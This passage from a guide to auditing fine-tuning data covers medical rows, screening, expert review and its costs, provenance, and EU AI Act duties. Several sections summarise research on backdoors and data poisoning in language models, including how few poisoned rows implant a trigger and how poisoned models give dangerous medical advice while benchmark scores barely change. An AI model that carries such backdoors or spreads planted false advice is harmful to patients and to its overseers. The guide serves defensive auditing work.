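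The 0.001% figure is for pretraining data, so it doesn't transfer to fine-tuning. It would be a tenth of one row in the medical dataset, but 2.6 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, or about 1,500 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

The two cases also differ in how false text could get into the data. According to Artsi and colleagues, about 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from web sources that nobody moderates, so an outsider could add false text without dealing with the model's developer. By contrast, an organisation that commissions 10,000 rows can know who wrote each one.

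The unchanged benchmark scores matter for both kinds of training. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores should serve at most as a coarse screening step. Leading models already score close to the maximum on licensing-style questions, some of which may have been in their training data.

### Checking rows against a knowledge graph

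Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that uses biomedical knowledge graphs to screen models' answers, not their training data. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entries, such as a link from a drug to a disease it treats. The defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

To screen training rows the same way, a program would have to split each answer into claims, match the names in each claim to entries in the graph, and look for a link that supports or contradicts the claim. Mistakes at any step would lower recall. For instance, if the program failed to recognise a brand name, it would leave the claim unchecked.

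The graph also has to contain the kind of fact that the answer gets wrong. A graph that only links drugs to diseases would support the methotrexate answer, because the drug suits rheumatoid arthritis and only the schedule is wrong. Wrong numerical thresholds were the most common error in Masimov and colleagues' cardiology statements, and checking for them would require dosing tables and dated guidelines. A legal graph would have to record exclusions, for example that GINA doesn't cover life insurance.

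A missing link is weak evidence of an error, because a new treatment may not be in the graph yet. So the program should report claims the graph contradicts separately from claims it doesn't cover. An expert can then read all the contradicted claims, and the uncovered claims that could do serious harm.

Precision would be much lower on training data in which few rows are wrong. If half the answers in the original test were harmful, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 21%. The rate would be lower if harmful answers made up less of the test. At 21%, the check would flag 276 of the 300 wrong medical rows and about 2,050 correct ones, a precision of 12%. Recall could also be lower than 91.9%, particularly if an adversary chose a claim that the graph doesn't cover.

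### Counting poisoned rows instead of percentages

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor changes as models grow. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

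At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned rows, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. The number of poisoned rows also mattered far more than their share when the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. According to the curves the researchers fitted, the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size, so a dataset with 100 times as many rows would need only a handful more poisoned ones.

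*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for poisoning that makes a model reveal its training data. As the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 rows, with the number of poisoned rows held at 100, one model reproduced 6.5% to 7.5% of the data almost word for word, and another reproduced about 6%.

These results undermine any tolerance stated only as a percentage.

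| Rows in the dataset | Wrong rows allowed at 0.5% | Share represented by 50 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

A tolerance of 0.5% allows 50 wrong rows in the 10,000-row medical dataset, at the lower end of the range that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a dataset ten times larger, it would allow far more than an adversary needed in those tests. The 5% warning line for broad misbehaviour is even less suitable, since it allows 500 wrong rows in 10,000.

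An organisation cannot treat 49 as a safe number either, because the count depends on how it trains the model. In a set of 1,000 rows, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate. A lower rate might therefore offer some protection, but it would also make the model learn more slowly from the correct rows.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. There is also reason to doubt that it holds for every false fact. An odd trigger phrase appears in no clean row, so nothing in the data contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned rows. Correct text contradicts a false dose of a common drug, but there is less such text for a rare drug, so a false dose of a rare drug may act more like a trigger.

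Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a larger share of poisoned data is needed when the false advice has no trigger. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 hospital notes to discourage vaccination, recommend a dangerous drug combination or order unnecessary scans. The more of the data they poisoned, the more often the models gave bad advice. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when they had poisoned about 75% of the data. They conclude that corrupting complex medical tasks takes a higher concentration of poisoned rows than corrupting simpler general ones.

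That experiment can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned rows from the effect of their number, because with 1,000 notes a larger share also meant more poisoned rows. But the two studies are compatible. Clean rows on the same task probably counteract false advice that has no trigger, but do little against a behaviour tied to a phrase that the clean rows never contain. An auditor therefore needs to limit both the share of wrong rows within each topic and the number of unchecked rows that any one contributor can supply.

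### Controlling who can change the data

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences against poisoning by stage. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious rows. During training, they can favour reliable rows or reduce the effect of poisoned ones. After training, a small clean dataset can help detect or repair a poisoned model.

An organisation that commissions its own data can also control who adds to it. Souly and colleagues point out that adversaries could infiltrate the external contractors who supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning public web pages. The experiments above didn't test the following controls, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

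A provenance record states where a row came from. It should give the author, the date, the source the author consulted, any language model that helped, and every later edit with the editor's name. The model's name matters because of subliminal learning. When an auditor finds a suspicious row, the record makes it possible to find others by the same person. If 40 contractors wrote equal shares of the medical dataset, reading all 250 rows by that person would cost $1,250 at $5 a row. The record doesn't show that a row is true.

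The record should also allow searches by source. Several honest contractors may have copied the same corrupted web page, in which case checking one person's work would miss most of the damage. The system that collects the rows should write the record automatically, because an adversary could lie when filling in a form.

Limiting each contributor's share of the data reduces the harm one person can do. An overall limit isn't enough, because even 2% of the medical dataset is 200 rows, far more than the 50 in the earlier example. A second limit could prevent anyone from writing more than a quarter of the rows on any one drug. Under the weighted-vote model from the second section, if the other rows are correct and equally similar to the question, this would keep the chance that the model gives that person's false answer at 25% or less. That is still far too high for an infant dose, so reviewers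 would still need to check the rows.

The important limit against a backdoor is the number of rows each contributor can add without a second person's review. If that limit is ten, adding 50 poisoned rows without review takes at least five contributors. The organisation must also verify contributors' identities, or one person could open five accounts. Small specialist projects may have only two or three qualified authors, so they will have to rely more on full review.

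High-severity claims need independent sources. For each dose, contraindication or emergency instruction, the auditor could require the row to match two references that the contributor did not choose, such as the regulator's approved drug label and a national formulary. Two websites that copied the same page count as one source. This check works even when a false row is persuasive or matches the rows around it, because the auditor compares the claim with sources outside the dataset.

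Signing the audited data makes later changes detectable. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and the auditor signs it with a private cryptographic key. Before training starts, another program recomputes the hash and checks the signature. A mismatch means someone has changed the file since the auditor approved it. The auditor should sign only after removing all planted errors and checking all corrections, because a file that contained errors when it was signed will still pass this check. Each later version needs a review of every changed row and a new signature.

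### Testing the model on chosen topics

Targeted questions can reveal poisoning that benchmarks miss. In Yang and colleagues' test cases, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine 99.5% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data, but only 20.4% of the time after fine-tuning on poisoned data. It recommended the dangerous drug combination 0.5% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 60.2% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning.

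The same models' scores on three medical benchmarks changed much less. In nine comparisons, the poisoned model scored between 6.5 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher than its clean counterpart. The paper describes the scores as at the same level, which is slightly generous because at least two of the falls were larger than chance would normally explain. But an organisation with only the poisoned model could not make this comparison, and it could not tell from a score a few points lower which advice had changed.

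An auditor should write questions about every high-severity topic, including those where the audit found no errors. Three questions about each of 200 drugs would produce 600 answers. A program could check the doses against a formulary, and an expert could read the mismatches and all answers about the most dangerous drugs.

The auditor should also ask each question in several ways. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the test prompts, the success rate of their fine-tuning attack fell by an average of about 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama 3.3 70B. Advice that changes with the wording is therefore a warning sign, but consistent advice doesn't rule out planted errors, because an adversary who expects this test can largely defeat it.

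Backdoors are harder to test for because the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The poisoned models in the study by Souly and colleagues behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so even when the prompt contained a phrase similar to it. Some defences look for improbable words that might be triggers, but the researchers warn that these defences can raise false alarms because ordinary data also contains many oddities.

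The auditor has to test a model trained on the complete dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned rows with little effect on their own could create a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean rows. A pilot model trained only on one suspicious contributor's rows could therefore look harmless even though the same rows would affect the final model.

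Further training on correct examples can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the behaviour they had planted. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. They knew which behaviour to counteract, but an auditor usually won't. It is still sensible to finish training with expert-written examples on the most dangerous topics, provided the auditor tests the model again afterwards.

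Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the defender inspects it. To keep that advantage, the auditor should draw the random sample, write their own planted errors and choose the test questions only after contributors have delivered their rows.

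## A complete audit of 10,000 medical rows, with costs

The order of the checks matters because most of them produce a number that a later one needs. The auditor sets tolerances, estimates the error rate from a sample, screens every row with a language model and sends the flagged rows to experts. A pilot run comes next if it is worth the cost. The auditor then corrects or deletes the wrong rows, tests the rows that passed the screen, and decides whether to train. For the medical dataset, this costs about $31,000, nearly all of it for experts' time.

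### Prices and assumptions

Screening costs little even with the strongest public models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of 9 November 2026. If the judge reads 4,000 tokens per row, including guideline passages, and writes 1,500, each row costs about 9 cents and the full dataset costs $920.

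OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list price, but batch jobs cost half as much, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10 per million tokens on 18 November, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At those prices, auditing the dataset would cost $230. Astra's training data ends in May 2026, so its prompt would have to include any guideline revised since then.

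Pilot runs need graphics processors. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). Newer chips cost more, with implied prices on 28 November of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)).

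Every figure in the next table is an assumption.

| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Wrong rows | 300 of 10,000 |
| Screen's recall | 75% |
| Screen's false positive rate | 8% |
| Clinician's pay, December 2026 | $100 an hour |
| Expert's time per row | 5 minutes |
| Expert's recall without help | 60% |
| Share of correctly flagged errors that experts confirm | 85% |

Earlier examples allowed three minutes per row. Five minutes leaves time to look up a source and record the reason, and brings the cost to $8.33 a row. Experts should recognise more errors among the flagged rows than in ordinary reading, because the judge shows them the suspect sentence and the passage that contradicts it. Nobody has measured the 85% figure on data like this, so the auditor has to test it with planted errors.

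### Tolerances, a sample and planted errors

The auditor first groups the rows by the worst harm a wrong answer could do, and sets a tolerance for each group. Suppose 400 rows are in groups whose tolerance is too low to confirm by checking a sample. These include the 33 rows on infant doses, where no errors are acceptable, and the 200 on side effects, where at most two errors are acceptable. Two experts each read all 400 rows, which takes 67 hours in total. The figures below ignore the errors the experts find.

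Experts then read 500 random rows mixed with 100 planted errors, which takes another 50 hours. They find nine real errors and 60 planted ones, as in the earlier example, so the corrected error rate is 3% (1.5% to 5.8%).

The auditor chooses a threshold for the judge by running it on the 491 sampled rows that the experts passed and on the planted errors. If the false positive rate is 8%, the judge will flag about 39 of the 491. An expert should look at those 39 again, since a few may be real errors that the first reader missed. The auditor should hold back some planted errors for a final test of the judge.

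### The screen and the expert review

The screen flags 1,001 rows, of which 225 are wrong and 776 are correct. Experts need 83 hours to read them at five minutes each. They confirm 191 of the wrong rows, so 109 wrong rows remain, about 1.1% of the dataset. One expert who read all 10,000 rows without a screen would need 833 hours and find 180 wrong rows.

The two approaches find similar numbers of errors, and the screen would find fewer than the unaided expert if its recall fell below about 71%. Its advantage is that it takes a tenth of the expert time. A simple formula gives the reading cost of each confirmed error:

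cost per error = cost of reading a row ÷ (share of those rows that are wrong × share of the errors that experts confirm)

Finding one error costs $8.33 ÷ (0.225 × 0.85), or about $44, in the flagged rows and $8.33 ÷ (0.03 × 0.6), or $463, in the whole dataset. In the 8,999 rows that the screen passed, only 0.83% of which are wrong, it costs about $1,670. Reading every row that a good screen has passed is therefore a very expensive way to find the remaining errors.

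The auditor should add 100 test rows to the 1,001 flagged ones. Fifty contain planted errors, each with an accurate objection from the judge, to test whether experts confirm 85% of real errors. The other 50 are correct answers with plausible but false objections, to test whether experts assess the answer themselves or just accept the objection.

### Less favourable assumptions

The following table changes one assumption at a time. Costs include $920 for the screen, except in the unaided reading.

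| Case | Rows read | Expert hours | Errors confirmed | Errors left | Cost | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and expert review | 1,001 | 83 | 191 | 109 | $9,262 | $48 |
| One unaided expert reads everything | 10,000 | 833 | 180 | 120 | $83,333 | $463 |
| Screen has 40% recall | 896 | 75 | 102 | 198 | $8,387 | $82 |
| Experts accept every flag | 1,001 | 83 | 225 | 75 | $9,262 | $41 |
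| Error rate is 0.3% | 820 | 68 | 19 | 11 | $7,754 | $405 |

A screen with 40% recall leaves more errors than the unaided expert does. The low recall is hard to notice because the screen flags 896 rows instead of 1,001, and the experts' work looks much the same. Planting realistic errors offers the best chance of detecting it.

Experts who accept every flag leave the fewest errors, 75, but they also mark 776 correct rows as wrong. If the organisation deletes those rows, it loses 8% of its good data. If it rewrites them and a tenth of the rewrites introduce a mistake, the audit adds 78 errors and the dataset ends with 153. The correct rows with false objections would reveal this problem, because experts who defer to the judge would mark those as wrong too.

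At an error rate of 0.3%, experts would see only one real error in every 36 flagged rows. They may become less attentive, like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancer was rare. If they confirmed 60% of the flagged errors instead of 85%, they would find about 14 instead of 19. An organisation with a tolerance of 0.5% might prefer to skip the full screen and spend the money on the most dangerous topics, but it would first have to know that the error rate was that low. A sample of 500 rows could not establish this, because if reviewers found one error in it, the upper limit after correction would still be about 1.9%.

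Clinicians' pay changes the cost but hardly affects the choice of method. At $200 an hour, the review would cost about $16,700 and the unaided reading about $167,000, while the screen would cost the same.

### A second screen or a second expert

Of the 109 remaining errors, the screen missed 75, and the experts wrongly dismissed 34 that it had flagged. A second screen can find some of the 75, and a second expert can find some of the 34 by rereading the 810 flagged rows that the first expert didn't confirm.

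The second screen should use a model from another family. The table shows results under two assumptions about how often both families miss the same subtle medical errors. GPT-6.2 Sol reads the 8,999 rows that passed the first screen for $207 and flags 8% of the correct ones. Experts again confirm 85% of the errors it flags.

| Extra step | Errors confirmed | Expert hours | Cost | Cost per error |
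|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second screen, flags half of the 75 | 32 | 63 | $6,469 | $203 |
| Second screen, flags a fifth of the 75 | 13 | 61 | $6,281 | $493 |
| Second expert, catches half of the 34 | 17 | 68 | $6,750 | $400 |

With these figures, the second screen is the better purchase if it flags more than about a quarter of the errors that the first screen missed. That threshold rises to about 43% if the second expert could catch 85% of the dismissed errors. The auditor can estimate the share that the second screen flags by running it on the planted errors that the first screen missed. If the first screen missed 25 of 100 planted errors and the second flags ten of those, the share is roughly 40%, though 25 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

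A second expert is worth more when the first is weak. If the first expert confirms only half of the 225 flagged errors, about 112 remain in rows that the expert dismissed. A second expert who catches half of those finds 56, at about $130 each. The cost per error of a second screen would rise to about $345, even if it flagged half of the 75 errors that the first screen missed, because reviewers would fail to recognise many of the errors it flagged.

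### When a pilot run pays

The 3.2 hours of influence scoring estimated earlier from Kowal and colleagues' timings would cost about $9 on an H100. If training the pilot and preparing the inverse Hessian bring the total to 15 chip-hours, the compute would cost $41. An engineer might also spend 20 hours on the work, which adds $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

Reading the top-ranked rows costs far more. In the best case, influence scores would do as well on the medical rows as f-INE did on biased instructions about one politician, where the top fifth of the ranking held about 60% of the bad rows. The top 1,800 of the 8,999 passed rows would then contain 45 of the 75 errors. Experts would spend 150 hours reading them and find 27 of the 45, at a total cost of about $630 per error found. That is much cheaper than reading the passed rows at random, but more expensive than a second screen.

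Influence scores are more useful for tracing a known mistake. Suppose the pilot gets 12 trusted questions wrong, and a search for the drug names doesn't explain why. For each question, an expert reads the 20 rows with the most harmful scores, which takes 20 hours in total. If half of the mistakes come from the data and each of those occurs in three rows, the expert could find 18 wrong rows at about $225 each. If each occurs in only one row, the cost rises to about $670 per row. A pilot is therefore worth its cost mainly when the auditor suspects that an error repeats and has a trusted question that exposes it.

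The cost is easier to justify if the organisation already plans to compare models trained on the data before and after cleaning. The model trained on the original data can then serve as the pilot, leaving only the scoring and reading to pay for.

### Corrections and the full bill

Correcting the 191 confirmed errors takes 19 hours at six minutes each. The next table includes the work of measuring the reviewers and the screen, which a quote for "expert review" may leave out.

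| Step | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of 400 high-severity rows | 67 | $6,667 |
| Writing 200 test rows, ten minutes each | 33 | $3,333 |
| Reading 500 random rows and 100 planted errors | 50 | $5,000 |
| Screening every row | 0 | $920 |
| Reading 1,001 flagged rows | 83 | $8,342 |
| Reading 100 test rows mixed with the flagged ones | 8 | $833 |
| Correcting 191 rows | 19 | $1,910 |
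| Reading 400 rows that the screen passed | 33 | $3,333 |
| Rereading 100 dismissed rows | 8 | $833 |
| Total | About 300 | About $31,200 |

More than 40% of the expert time goes into measurement. An organisation could skip this and get an equally clean dataset, but it would have no evidence of how clean the dataset was. A second screen would add about $6,500 to the cost and could reduce the remaining errors from 109 to 77. The table omits second readings of dangerous corrections, which would cost $8.33 each.

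### Testing the rows that the screen passed

After the review, experts read 400 random rows from the 8,999 that the screen passed. These should contain about three errors, and reviewers with 60% recall will catch about two. The auditor should mix in planted errors and some flagged rows without saying which are which, because reviewers may read a row less carefully if they know it passed.

Two errors in 400 rows is a rate of 0.5%, or 0.83% after correcting for the reviewers' recall. At that rate, all the passed rows together would contain 75 errors, which happens to be the true number in this example. But the 95% interval runs from about 9 errors to about 270, even if the auditor knows the reviewers' recall exactly.

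The result also can't confirm that the screen has a recall of 75%. If its recall were only 40%, reviewers would see nearly five errors in the sample on average, but they would still have a 15% chance of seeing two or fewer. Finding none wouldn't be conclusive either, because that would happen about 13% of the time with 75 errors still present, and the upper limit would still be about 110 errors.

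The test is better at exposing a serious failure. If reviewers found ten errors in the 400 rows, at least 180 would probably remain, and the auditor should fix the screen before going further. Even two errors can be informative if they share a cause. If both confuse daily and weekly doses, for example, searching for similar rows may find more errors than a larger random sample would.

Because the sample comes only from passed rows, it can't detect the 34 errors that experts dismissed, which are almost a third of the remaining errors. A second expert should therefore reread 100 of the 810 dismissed rows. Those 100 should contain about four errors. Neither test can detect a misconception that the judge and all the reviewers share.

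### Deciding when to stop

The auditor should write the stopping rules before reading any rows. Otherwise, a deadline may decide how many errors are acceptable.

Under the earliest rule, the organisation should send the dataset back to its makers if reviewers confirm five or more errors in the first 50 random rows. With a true error rate of 3% and 60% recall, this would happen in fewer than one audit in 300, so a false alarm is unlikely. Under a second rule, the audit pauses if experts catch fewer than half of the planted errors, because having the same people read more rows would achieve little until the auditor knows why they missed so many.

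For ordinary rows, the auditor can stop when finding the next error would cost more than the organisation is willing to pay. If it will pay up to $300 per error, the second screen at $203 is worthwhile, provided it flags half of the first screen's misses. A second expert at $400 and a full reading of the passed rows both cost too much. The estimated error rate must also be within tolerance before the auditor stops. If the organisation wants to claim that the data meets the tolerance, the upper limit of that estimate must be within it too. To claim that fewer than 2% of the passed rows are wrong, reviewers would need to read about 800 of them and find no more than four errors.

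The organisation should not use cost to decide when to stop auditing the high-severity rows. The two experts compare their verdicts on each topic, and if the second found an error that the first missed, a third reads that topic in full. If the third still finds errors, the organisation should leave the topic out of the training data and have the model refer those questions to a clinician.

In the example, about 1.1% of the rows are still wrong, which is below both the 5% warning line for broad misbehaviour and the 5% tolerance for common coughs. The auditor can approve the rows if no author or template has a much higher error rate. The infant doses and side effects need separate approval from the experts who read them.

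### Signs of a failed audit

Some results should make the auditor doubt the procedure before believing its estimate.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts catch no planted errors | They didn't read the rows, or the planted errors never reached them | Check the files, then repeat the reading with other experts |
| Experts catch every planted error | The errors are too crude, or somebody leaked the list | Plant subtler errors, based on confirmed natural ones |
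| One contributor wrote most of the flagged rows | Carelessness, poisoning, or a correct speciality that the judge doesn't know | Have a specialist read that person's flagged and passed rows |
| Experts confirm nearly all flags | They defer to the judge, or the error rate is far above the estimate | Check their verdicts on the correct rows with false objections |
| Experts confirm almost no flags | The judge uses an old guideline, or the experts are hurrying | Compare the cited passages and reading times |
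| The screen flags 40% of the rows instead of 10% | The references suit another country or patient group | Recheck the screen on rows that experts have passed |
| The final file still contains a planted error | Somebody cleaned the wrong version | Stop the training run and rebuild the file |

A contributor who wrote most of the flagged rows may have written most of the dataset, so the auditor should compare rates instead of totals. If someone wrote 250 rows, the screen should flag about 25 of them. If it flags 150, that person's rows need a full reading.

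### The audit record and Article 10

The record should let another auditor repeat the work and reach the same numbers. It should contain the hashes of the original and approved files, the origin of each row, the tolerances and the names of the people who set them, and the method used to draw each sample. For every row an expert read, it should also give the verdict, the reason, the source consulted, the reviewer and the date.

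The record should give the screen's exact model version, prompt, reference texts and threshold, along with the judge's output for all 10,000 rows. It should list each planted error and confirm its removal, and show the old and new text of each correction. The auditor's final statement should give the estimated number of remaining errors with its interval, the topics left out and the reasons for approving the rest, since a later reader would learn very little from a signature under "expert-reviewed".

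In the European Union, some organisations will have a legal duty to keep much of this information. Article 10 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces as amended in July 2026, sets rules for the data used to build and test high-risk AI systems. The data must suit the system's purpose and reflect the people it will serve. It must also be complete and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary above the text leaves out "to the best extent possible", but the summary isn't legally binding.

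Article 10 gives no maximum error rate, so an organisation that still expects 109 errors would need to explain why it could not reasonably have searched further. The costs per error above could support that explanation. The rule also covers test data, so an outdated trusted set could cause legal as well as technical problems.

The article requires appropriate practices for collecting, labelling, cleaning and updating data, and for recording where it came from. Developers must also state their assumptions, look for biases that could affect health or safety, and identify gaps in the data. The data must fit the place where people will use the system, so answers written for American patients may not suit a German hospital. Searching for wrong rows covers only some of these requirements.

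The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the data's provenance, how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Its example of a cleaning method is outlier detection, which misses most subtle professional errors, so documentation that names only that method would be weak evidence of a careful audit.

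None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment (National Law Review), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A medical assistant doesn't count as high-risk merely because it answers health questions, so its developer has to check whether it falls into either category.

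The EU postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows an official harmonised standard is presumed by law to comply. But by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated that month. Until the others are ready, developers have to describe and justify their own methods.
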